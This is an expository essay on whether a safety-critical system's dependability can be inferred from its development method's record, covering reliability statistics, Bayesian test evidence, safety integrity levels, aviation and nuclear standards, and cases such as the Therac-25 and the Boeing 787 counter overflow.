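# Justifying a System's Safety from the Error Record of the Methods Used to Build It

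## The argument and the terms it needs

Developers of safety-critical systems often argue that a new system can be trusted because they built earlier ones the same way and those have not failed. A firm whose last ten railway signalling systems have run for years without an accident will tend to trust the eleventh, and so will its customers. Their trust rests on the firm's development method and that method's record. The method is everything that goes into producing and checking a system: the people, tools, languages, reviews and tests, and, for an AI model, the data and training procedure. The record is the failures and failure-free use that people have observed in earlier systems built by the same method.

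Manufacturers rely on the argument when they put a product on sale. Regulators rely on it when they accept a prescribed way of working as grounds for a licence, and some safety standards build it in by tying recommended methods to graded "safety integrity levels". AI developers use a version of it when they predict how the next model will behave from the results of using a training procedure on earlier models. All of them have to decide whether to let a system into service, and with what restrictions, before it has much history of its own. They could test the finished system instead, but demonstrating the lowest failure rates would take impractically long.

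Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, restated the intuition as a statistical argument. The new product counts as one member of a larger population, such as everything the same organisation has made by similar methods, and what engineers know about the population carries over to the product. They saw two ways for the inference to go wrong. The earlier products may be too few to reveal what the population is like, or the new product may not belong to the population at all, because something important about it is new. Spelled out a little further, the argument has five premises:

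1. Earlier systems had a low error rate.
2. Someone measured that rate properly.
3. The development method caused the low rate.
4. The developer built the new system by the same method.
5. People will use the new system in conditions comparable to those the earlier systems met.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. On measurement, Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, wanted to see both a repeatable method and measured high reliability across its products. They knew of only two organisations that even claimed to have both, an IBM unit in Houston and Hitachi in Japan. Cause is harder to establish, because a team of gifted programmers working on easy problems will compile a good record under almost any method. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, pointed out that the clean way to rule this out is to repeat a whole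 development with only the method changed, which hardly anyone can afford. On sameness, Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. They had no answer because nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

Experts disagree about how much these doubts weaken the argument. In a factory, inspectors sample items from the line to learn about the process, and so about the items they did not sample. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) denied that this works for software, because teams rarely produce the same thing twice and even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed programs. It concluded that the link between process and product is too weak to count as evidence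 of dependability. Littlewood and Strigini thought that statistical evidence about a method could support modest claims. The two positions are probably closer than they sound, since both reject using a method's reputation to support extreme claims.

### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a system that can cause a failure when some input or condition triggers it. A failure is an occasion on which the system does not do what people require of it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, put a third term between the two, the "error", for the part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong and may lead to a failure. They call a fault dormant until it produces such an error. (The phrase "error rate" is looser. It covers any count of faults or failures divided by size, use or number of systems, so it means little until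 someone adds which.)

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, shows that the same software fault can be harmless in one machine and deadly in another. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, document six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault that contributed to the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. The fault injured nobody there because the Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that worked independently of the software. The manufacturer left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Nobody recognised the fault in the Therac-20 until the accidents, and its good record reflected the software and interlocks working together. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that reused software is safe because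 it has been used extensively.

A system can also fail while meeting its specification. The National Research Council recounts the landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993. The software blocked reverse thrust unless both main landing gears were under compression, which was meant to show that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, and it overran the runway. The software met its specification, but the specification was wrong, so the landing would have counted as a success in a record of only departures from specification.

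### Design faults and wear

Hardware parts wear out or break at more or less random times, which is why engineers fit spares. If one pump has a one in a thousand chance of breaking during a mission, and four pumps break independently, the chance of losing all four is one in a trillion. Identical copies of a program don't give this protection. Littlewood describes software as pure design, meaning that it has no physical source of failure and all its failures come from human mistakes in working out what the program should do. Every copy contains the same mistakes, so copies that meet the same conditions fail together.

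In an airworthiness directive, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), warned that a Boeing 787 powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current power. After that time, a software counter in the generator control units overflows and the unit goes into a failsafe mode. The figure probably comes from a signed 32-bit counter ticking a hundred times a second, which runs out after about 248.5 days. According to HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*, Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, and it would affect all four main control units if crews had powered them up at the same time. Having four units protects very well against wear, but it gave no more protection against this fault than having one. Operators first had to switch the power off at intervals, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*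 (2018) later required new software.

The makers of the Therac-25 reasoned about software as if it were a hardware component. Their safety analysis of March 1983 excluded residual programming errors and stated that programs do not degrade through wear or fatigue. That is true, but a design fault is present from the first day. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at 10⁻¹¹, and Leveson and Turner could find no justification for that figure.

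Hardware of comparable complexity also has design faults, so replacing the program with circuits usually does not avoid them. Having separate teams write different versions of a program helps, but in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, the improvement was much smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, and different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

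### Faults, failures and harm

Engineers have two main ways to express how often a system fails. For a system that is idle most of the time, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, they use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. A pfd of 10⁻⁴ means one failure in 10,000 demands on average. For a system that runs continuously, they use a failure rate per hour. The best-known figure is 10⁻⁹ per hour for flight-critical systems in civil aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

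Both measures depend on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or situation arises in real use. For example, a word processor that crashes on long footnotes will fail more often for a historian who uses them regularly than for a novelist who rarely does. Littlewood therefore thinks it misleading to talk of "the" reliability of a program, and adds that nobody can infer how a program will perform in one environment from its failures in another.

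Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, point out that a probability of failure on demand (pfd) describes one program facing many demands, while the quality of a development method shows across many programs. A million failure-free demands on a single product are therefore a lot of evidence about that product but only one data point about the method.

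An "error rate" can mean faults per thousand lines of code, failures per hour of use, or harm per year, and a low figure for one does not guarantee a low figure for the others. Suppose a program of 100,000 lines has half a fault per thousand lines, so 50 faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. If all 50 faults were like that, the program would fail about once a century. If just one of them caused a failure every hundred hours, the program would fail almost 90 times a year, with the same number of faults per line. A method that halves the number of faults could therefore leave the failure rate nearly unchanged, if the faults it removes are those that rarely cause failures.

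Estimating the harm from failures also requires knowing what each failure does and how often the system is called on. The National Research Council gives the example of a railway signal. A wrong "stop" every 10,000 hours might be tolerable because it only delays a train, while a wrong "go" would be tolerable only once in 100 million hours. The council also imagines a protection system that must fail no more than once in a thousand demands, in a plant that should make at most ten demands a year. At those limits, the system fails about once a century. If the plant turns out to make a hundred demands a year, the expected time between failures drops to ten years, even though the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is unchanged. The council would take such a system out of service, or protect the plant another way, until someone had re-examined the case for it.

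### The rate and the confidence in it

An assessor who says "I am 90% sure that the pfd is no worse than one in a thousand" is describing both the system and their own knowledge of it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating this confidence formally, since an assessor can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty. They call much of the doubt epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the assessor does not know. Another month of testing without failures reduces this doubt but does not change the system's failure rate.

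Bayesian updating is the standard way to calculate how new evidence changes the probability that a system will miss its target failure rate. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before seeing the new evidence. Each rate then becomes more or less probable depending on how likely the evidence would be if that rate were the true one. The updated probabilities are the posterior. In an illustration by Strigini and Fenton, the target is a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁴ per demand. The record of earlier products from a "mediocre" process gives a prior in which the new product has a 21% chance of missing the target. After it passes 10,000 tests, that chance falls to 5%.

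They did the same calculation for an "improved" process, with a prior risk of 5% and a posterior risk of 1%. Before any testing, the better process therefore had the same 5% risk that the mediocre one reached only after 10,000 tests. They invented the distributions for the example, but the comparison shows why assessors consider a method's record. Without a prior, the same number of passed tests gives the same confidence bound whether the system was built by the best professionals on the market or by unskilled amateurs, and hardly anyone believes the two deserve equal confidence. The difficulty is justifying a good prior, since an assessor can just as easily make one up.

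### The decision

This reasoning normally goes into a safety case (the National Research Council calls it a "dependability case"), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A small safety case for a radiotherapy machine might start from the goal that the machine must not harm people and derive the claim that the beam never exceeds a certain intensity. The support for that claim would be a mechanical interlock and test results showing that the interlock works. A method's record can be added as further support. The council objects to cases that contain little else, where a producer follows the prescribed process and then declares the product dependable without direct evidence from the product.

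Regulators still have to decide with the evidence they can get. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 despite limits to what it could verify about the aircraft's software. *Design for Validation*, a paper on building systems so that engineers can rigorously check them, quotes Brian Perry, the authority's head of avionics and electrical systems, conceding those limits.

The design of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor called for a software-based protection system with a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴. A simpler hard-wired backup covered most demands but not all. Littlewood recounts that late in the project, before the reactor began operating, it became clear that it would be very hard to justify the claim that the software met its target. By then, nobody could extend the backup without considerable delay. Analysts reworked the safety case for the whole plant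 and found, in what Littlewood called a "somewhat fortuitous" outcome, that 10⁻³ would be enough. Most people thought the software could achieve that level, and tests could in principle confirm it.

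## What tests of the finished system can show on their own

The relaxed target for Sizewell B's software was one failure in a thousand demands, which tests could in principle confirm. The number of tests needed is easy to calculate, but the same calculation gives impractically large numbers for the strictest targets in aviation. Engineers fall back on the record of a development method mainly because nobody can test a finished system for long enough to support the strictest claims.

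### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a protection system fails on each demand with probability p, and no demand influences the next. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p)², and n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants confidence C that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than p needs enough tests that a worse system would have at most a 1 − C chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

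n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing a pfd of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence requires −4.605 divided by −0.0001, or about 46,000, failure-free demands. When p is small, the number required is close to 4.6/p for 99% confidence and 3/p for 95%. A target ten times stricter therefore takes ten times as many tests, while going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. If simulating one reactor emergency took five minutes, 46,000 of them would take about 160 days, and the 4,600 needed for a pfd of 10⁻³ would take about 16 days.

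If a system runs continuously with a constant failure rate λ, its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ therefore takes about 4.6/λ hours without a failure. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, that is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years for a single copy. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from the standard IEC 61508 that contains both the 46,000 demands and the 4.6 billion hours. They think the assumptions behind such figures are unwarranted for most software.

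Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that 99% confidence in this sense means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 1% chance of passing. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 99% chance of being good enough. If a firm submits only bad systems, for example, every system that passes will be bad. Calculating the probability that a particular system is good enough requires a prior as well as the test result.

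The formula also applies only if no test fails. If the system fails once and the engineers don't change it, they need about 66,000 tests in total instead of 46,000. Usually they will fix the fault, and then the earlier tests were run on a different program. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change, unless someone can show that the change leaves the earlier results valid.

### Debugging and the clean run after it

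Discarding the results from before each fix seems wasteful, since a falling failure rate as engineers remove faults is also evidence. Reliability growth models use it by extrapolating from the times between successive failures. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054, so the estimate had grown less than fourfold while the testing time had grown almost twelvefold.

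They had consistently seen the same diminishing returns in their other work. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. A fix can also introduce a new fault. In some large systems, reliability eventually levels off because another fix is as likely to make things worse as better.

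NASA researchers Butler and Finelli carried the extrapolation to the aviation target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took data from an experiment with six programs and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure probability as bugs were removed. In one program, the probability of failing on a single input was 0.98 after the first bug and 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to keep its risk of failure below 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. If the fitted trend continued far beyond the data, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

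Suppose instead that engineers make a last fix and the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what someone with no other knowledge should conclude. They represented ignorance with a prior that gives every failure rate λ the same weight. After t₀ failure-free hours, Bayesian updating turns this into the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over this density gives:

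P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another million is about one in a thousand. Engineers would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing to have even odds that it would last another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the prior is rather unrealistic, because it spreads belief evenly over failure rates with no upper limit and so gives a lot of weight to terrible programs. But they thought classical and Bayesian answers would generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless the assessor starts with extremely strong beliefs. The gap between what anyone can observe and what the aviation target requires is far larger than a factor of ten.

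### More copies and faster tests

Running many copies at once shortens the time needed to collect a billion hours of testing, but usually not enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission, which means about 10¹⁰ hours between failures on average. The expected wait for the first failure is over 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They thought budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems. A single failure would also be too few for a trustworthy estimate of the failure rate.

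Adding up hours across copies also misses some faults that appear only after a long continuous run. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that any of them will run for two hours. The Boeing 787's generator control units, for example, had an overflow that occurred after 248 days of continuous running. A thousand units that each ran for 200 days would have collected 4.8 million failure-free hours without reaching it.

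Speeding up the tests works better for systems that seldom have to act. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's target needs only 16 days of testing. They gave this exception little weight. Flight control gets ten or more inputs a second, slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to check that every answer was right. But the exception matters a good deal in the nuclear industry, where emergency shutdown systems sit idle most of the time.

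Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They stood by their basic message because an assessor with millions of simulated tests has to worry less about the number of tests and more about the test harness, which feeds inputs to the program, and the test oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. If the oracle misses a certain kind of failure, running more tests will not reveal it.

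They also pointed out that their 1993 paper had never proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although people often cited it for one, such as a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the proposed UK EPR, a nuclear reactor, needed a pfd of 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B's protection as a whole.

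Engineers disagree about how to respond to these limits. Some whom Littlewood and Strigini respected thought that demanding probabilities for design faults wasted resources and invited self-delusion. Others took the infeasibility of showing 10⁻⁹ as a defence of aviation's existing practice of certifying software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini accepted neither position. They thought that if a calculation shows limited grounds for confidence in a flight control system before it enters service, the profession and the public are better off knowing. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, took a middle view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may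 miss chances to reduce risk.

### Miles for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to driverless cars, with miles in place of demands. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

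That is the best case, since it assumes nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to give a reasonably precise estimate of their fatality rate. The relative uncertainty of a rate based on x events is about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so reducing it to 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. If the cars are as safe as human drivers, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Safer cars would need even longer, because deaths would be rarer.

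More common events need much less driving. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or perhaps 382 counting unreported ones, so the formula gives between 0.8 and 1.6 million crash-free miles. Peter Bishop said on a mailing list for safety engineers that a hundred cars could cover a million miles in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A million miles on dry suburban roads would not be enough. The miles would also have to be free of crashes, and by 2015 Google's test fleet had been in 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles.

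A low crash rate doesn't show that the fatality rate is also low. Cars that are good at avoiding minor bumps could still be bad at avoiding the rare crashes that kill people, and a million miles of driving provide almost no information about those crashes.

### Whether the tests are independent and representative

The calculations so far assume that each test has the same chance of failure, regardless of earlier results. Daniels and Tudor give two simple programs for which this is false. One has a 16-bit counter that makes it fail on the 65,536th run. After 65,535 successes, the formula would give 99% confidence in a pfd of about 7 × 10⁻⁵, but the program would fail on the next run. The other program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without fault for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

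The usual defence of applying probability to software failures, which Daniels and Tudor quote and reject, is that a program always fails in the same circumstances, but nobody knows when those circumstances will arise. This is a fair reason to use probability at all, but it makes sampling harder because testers have to match real use in dates, stored data and running times as well as in inputs.

Tests can also depend on one another. An aircraft that flies into a storm stays in it for a while, so a control program that handles one gust badly may well handle the next one badly too. A first failure can also corrupt stored data and cause more failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, described this dependence with two numbers, the pfd and the chance that another failure follows a failure. The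 tests are independent if the two numbers are equal, but if a failure always follows a failure, every test has the same result as the first and running more of them doesn't help. A system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ would then have a 99.99% chance of passing 46,000 tests, compared with about 1% if the tests were independent.

Few assessors would believe in such perfect correlation, but many could not rule it out. Salako and Zhao examined the effect of this small doubt using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which picks the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with a few stated beliefs. In one example, the assessors gave a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests. As clean tests accumulated, their confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at first rose almost as fast as it would have if the tests were independent, but then peaked and fell towards zero.

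Passing more tests can lower confidence in a system. A good system that still has a fault should fail eventually. With a pfd of 10⁻⁵, it has only a 1% chance of passing 460,000 independent tests. But a bad system can pass any number of tests if they all succeed or fail together, perhaps because they were all too easy or the oracle was broken. After a long enough run without failures, a bad system with such tests becomes the more likely explanation.

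Salako and Zhao (2023) showed in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that even a slight doubt about whether test results are correlated can greatly weaken a reliability claim. In one case, 100,000 tests without a failure supported an upper bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability of failure on demand, with 99% confidence, if the assessor was certain that there was no positive correlation. If the assessor gave positive correlation a 0.35% chance, the bound rose to 0.1, which is about 2,000 times higher and practically useless.

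The collapse in confidence doesn't happen if the assessor has grounds to think that the system may be fault-free, since a fault-free system can also pass any number of tests. But worst-case confidence then has a ceiling, which is about 93% with a 70% prior belief that the system is fault-free and a 5% belief in positive correlation. A few failures can also help, because a mix of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation between the tests. The assessor then needs many more successful tests to make up for the failures.

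A regulator need not treat these worst cases as the most likely ones. For a reactor protection system that returns to the same state between rare demands, independence is a reasonable assumption. The results mainly help an assessor decide where to direct effort. After 100,000 tests with no reported failures, checking that the oracle detects some known failures is probably more useful than running another 100,000 tests.

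### Where the rest of the confidence comes from

Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned how reliable the switches were by watching many copies in use, and a regulator has to decide before that evidence exists.

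Calculations that look only at tests or miles are also somewhat artificial. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion among safety engineers, objected that nobody would develop a car without taking plenty of precautions first, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. Prior beliefs can greatly change the number of miles required. Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million, while Zhao and colleagues got figures from 69 to 476 million, depending on the prior beliefs.

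For the strictest claims, however, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior, which is what the engineer believes before testing. Littlewood and Strigini imagined an engineer who wants to show that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. One prior that leads to this result already gives the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and the thousand hours of testing raise this to 50%.

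Such a belief would most naturally come from the development method, and Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much a perfect record would justify. Suppose each project that uses the method has the same unknown chance of producing an ultra-reliable system, independently of the others, and that the assessor starts with no idea what this chance is. After n successes in n projects, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the eleventh system therefore still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Reducing that chance to one in a hundred would take 98 successes in a row.

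They thought even this was probably optimistic, because the next project may differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters. Most methods also lack good evidence that their earlier products were successes. A product that hasn't failed yet may not have run long enough to fail, and showing that it meets the aviation target would again take roughly a billion hours.

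## What safety standards assume about method and failure rate

Regulators can't wait a billion hours to find out whether a development method works, so they rely on standards in which committees of specialists specify which methods are good enough for which systems. Some committees assign a failure rate to each set of methods, and others decline to. In both cases, developers gain approval largely by showing how they built the software.

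### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety systems that contain electronics or software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it between 1998 and 2000 and issued a second edition in 2010. Engineers who apply it start from the hazards and work out how much each safety function must reduce the risk. For example, suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would rise dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail at most once in 500 demands, which is a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 2 × 10⁻³.

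The engineers use this figure to give the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems* (Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick, 2001) lists the range of failure rates for each level, with one scale for systems that act only on occasional demands and another for systems that run continuously or face frequent demands.

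| Level | Probability of failure on demand (pfd) | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The tank's shutdown system therefore needs SIL 2. The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ that gets one demand a year fails about once in 10,000 years, as does a continuously running system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

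For hardware, engineers can use failure data on the components to check whether a design meets its target. For software, they use the SIL to look up techniques in tables. Each technique has a grade at each SIL, up to "highly recommended", and a developer who skips a highly recommended technique has to explain why. According to Benediktsson and colleagues, the recommendations cover processes such as configuration management (keeping track of versions), activities such as code review, and techniques such as structured programming. They become more specific and stringent as the SIL rises.

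A developer who needs SIL 3 can therefore apply the techniques for that level and present the software as suitable for a SIL 3 function, without anyone having measured how often it fails. The standard recommends statistical testing, which Daniels and Tudor note is "highly recommended" for validating a SIL 4 system. But for a continuously running system, even the highest failure rate SIL 4 allows, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is too low to confirm by testing in practice.

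### Levels without a number in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers follow DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its core differs very little from that of DO-178B, the 1992 version. Developers give each piece of software a level based on how badly its failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. At higher levels, developers must meet more objectives and have independent people check more of them. One objective is to review whether the software requirements satisfy those of the wider system. A developer can use an alternative method if the certifier agrees.

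RTCA warns in DO-178C that developing software to one of these levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", so engineers can't use the level in an aircraft's safety calculations as they would a hardware failure rate. RTCA also declined to give guidance on models that predict reliability from features of the development process, such as how quickly a team finds defects, because it did not think the methods available at the time gave trustworthy results.

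*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes level A as corresponding to the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. RTCA's position is easier to defend than a table of SILs because it claims less. But anyone adding up an aircraft's risks has no figure to enter for the software and has to accept that level A work is enough.

Daniels and Tudor report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said at a meeting one of them attended that it would not accept a good development process as the only protection against a shared error that disables all of an aircraft's flight controls. When they wrote in 2022, EASA had still not formally issued the draft document containing this position.

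### A ceiling on claims in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators accept numerical reliability claims for software, but they limit how strong those claims can be. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide used by inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), by default limits the claim for a computer-based system to a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.3. The safety case therefore has to assume that the system fails on about three demands in ten. A plant operator who wants to claim a lower pfd has to justify it with two kinds of evidence.

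ONR calls the first kind "production excellence". The operator shows that the supplier followed accepted standards, ran a proper quality management system, tested every function, and had people who did not design the system check it against its specification. In the second kind, "independent confidence building", a team independent of the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods. The team might analyse the source code without running it, or run thousands of randomly selected tests that match real use.

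If the independent team finds many faults, ONR requires the operator to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. Finding many faults is evidence that the development method was poor, and a poor method has probably left other faults that the team missed.

ONR then links each safety class to techniques from IEC 61508 and to a reliability claim. The figures below are probabilities of failure on demand or, for systems that run continuously, dangerous failures per year.

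| Safety class | Techniques ONR initially expects | Claim it initially accepts | Best claim it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

These claims are more cautious than the ranges in IEC 61508. SIL 1 covers pfds from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹, but ONR starts by accepting only 10⁻¹. To claim 10⁻², an operator might need to apply the full range of SIL 1 techniques rigorously and add some from SIL 2. SIL 4 extends to 10⁻⁵, but ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the best claim that current techniques can justify for a single computer-based system. If a plant needs better protection than that and a failure could release a lot of radioactive material, ONR expects a simple hardware system as a backup.

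An assessor could in principle check a claim at this ceiling directly, with 46,000 failure-free tests for 99% confidence. ONR still wants the case for the software to rest mainly on engineering analysis, with statistics as support. It is somewhat less strict about models of a plant's overall risk, which use best estimates instead of cautious ones. For these models, 50% confidence may be enough, which takes about 7,000 failure-free tests for the same pfd, and ONR may accept an estimate below 10⁻⁴ in particular circumstances.

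Other nuclear regulators take a similar view. Eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, including ONR, agreed on the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). They treat any claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system with "extreme caution". They also refuse to let an operator claim a pfd of 10⁻⁴ for four combined systems by multiplying their individual pfds of 10⁻¹, because the systems might fail together.

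The 2026 revision updated the task force's chapter on operating experience but doesn't list changes to the chapter on software reliability. The task force gives credit for earlier installations only if the functions and the pattern of inputs can be shown to be the same. Even then, a good history counts as a kind of test result, and an operator cannot use it as evidence that the design is good. The task force considers its positions applicable to any artificial intelligence, including machine learning, that operators want to use in nuclear plants. The 2023 issue of ONR's own guide made no technical changes, and the guide is due for review in December 2026.

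### Where the numbers came from

Nobody seems to have derived the link between techniques and failure rates from data. Habli and colleagues quote the safety engineer Felix Redmill, who wrote in 2000 that the processes for each SIL were "the result of value judgements" about what would support a reasonable claim. In his view, following them carefully does not necessarily achieve the SIL. A year later, John McDermid concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption that the processes for higher SILs produce software with lower failure rates, though he acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive.

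Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, found no evidence that any existing software engineering standard was effective, meaning that using it properly improves the resulting software at a reasonable cost. They came across more than 250 standards, searched the literature for evidence about their effects, and ran a few small studies of company standards.

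They were more worried that committees generally write standards in a way that prevents anyone from finding out whether compliance improves the product. Many requirements are too vague for an assessor to determine objectively whether a developer has met them, so researchers can't compare the products of developers who complied with those of developers who didn't. Many standards also prescribe techniques that nobody has shown to be useful.

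Fenton and Neil thought committees had copied the form of standards from older branches of engineering because people expected standards to look that way. Rules about process suit car factories better than software teams. There was also no consensus on which software practices were best, so standards with similar names and aims contained very different models of good development. Their paper's main example was a draft of IEC 61508.

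Benediktsson and colleagues had similar trouble matching SILs with capability levels, which are grades from 0 to 5 for how well an organisation manages its processes. They compared the documents and concluded that even SIL 1 requires at least level 2. They also proposed level 3 for SIL 3 and level 4 for SIL 4, but admitted that they had only postulated these pairings.

These techniques may still work, and some are clearly necessary. If a team loses track of versions, for example, it can't know whether its test results apply to the program it delivers. But a developer could do every necessary thing on the list and still produce dangerous software, and following the list gives no reason to expect a pfd of 10⁻³ rather than 10⁻².

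### The gap between process and product

Habli and colleagues argue that there is a "large inductive gap" between following a good process and achieving a required failure rate. When developers can't demonstrate the rate, standards let them offer confidence in the process instead. An assessor then has to decide whether that confidence is high enough for the required rate.

Suppose a team builds a train's braking controller by the SIL 3 process and keeps excellent records. The records give an assessor good reason to believe that the team ran the tests it reports and that the results are accurate. But the assessor also needs a reason to think that those tests would have revealed the braking failures that matter, and compliance with the process doesn't provide one. Habli and colleagues want developers to give that reason in an argument about the product that explains how the evidence shows that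 each safety function does what it must.

The National Research Council, which had said in 2007 that the link between process and product was too weak to count as evidence, proposed a similar remedy. Developers would state exactly which properties the system has, preferably in numbers, and under what assumptions. They would then provide evidence for those properties, in a form that outsiders could review for at most a tenth of what it cost to assemble. They could use any process they liked, provided they had the expertise to choose well.

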